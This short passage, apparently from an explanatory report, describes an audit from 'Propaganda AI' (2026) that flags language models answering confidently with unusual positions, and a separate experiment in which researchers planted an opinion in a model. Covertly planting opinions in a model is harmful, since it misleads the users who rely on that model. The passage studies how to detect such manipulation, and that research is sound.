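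Another option is an audit described in *Propaganda AI* (2026), which flags a model when it answers with great certainty but takes an unusual position compared with other models. The audit gave 360 prompts to a model from each of five families and found recurring differences on 9 of 12 sensitive topics. An attacker could have caused these differences, but so could the developer's choice of data, its safety training or chance. In a separate experiment, the researchers knew the cause because they had planted an opinion about a concept themselves.
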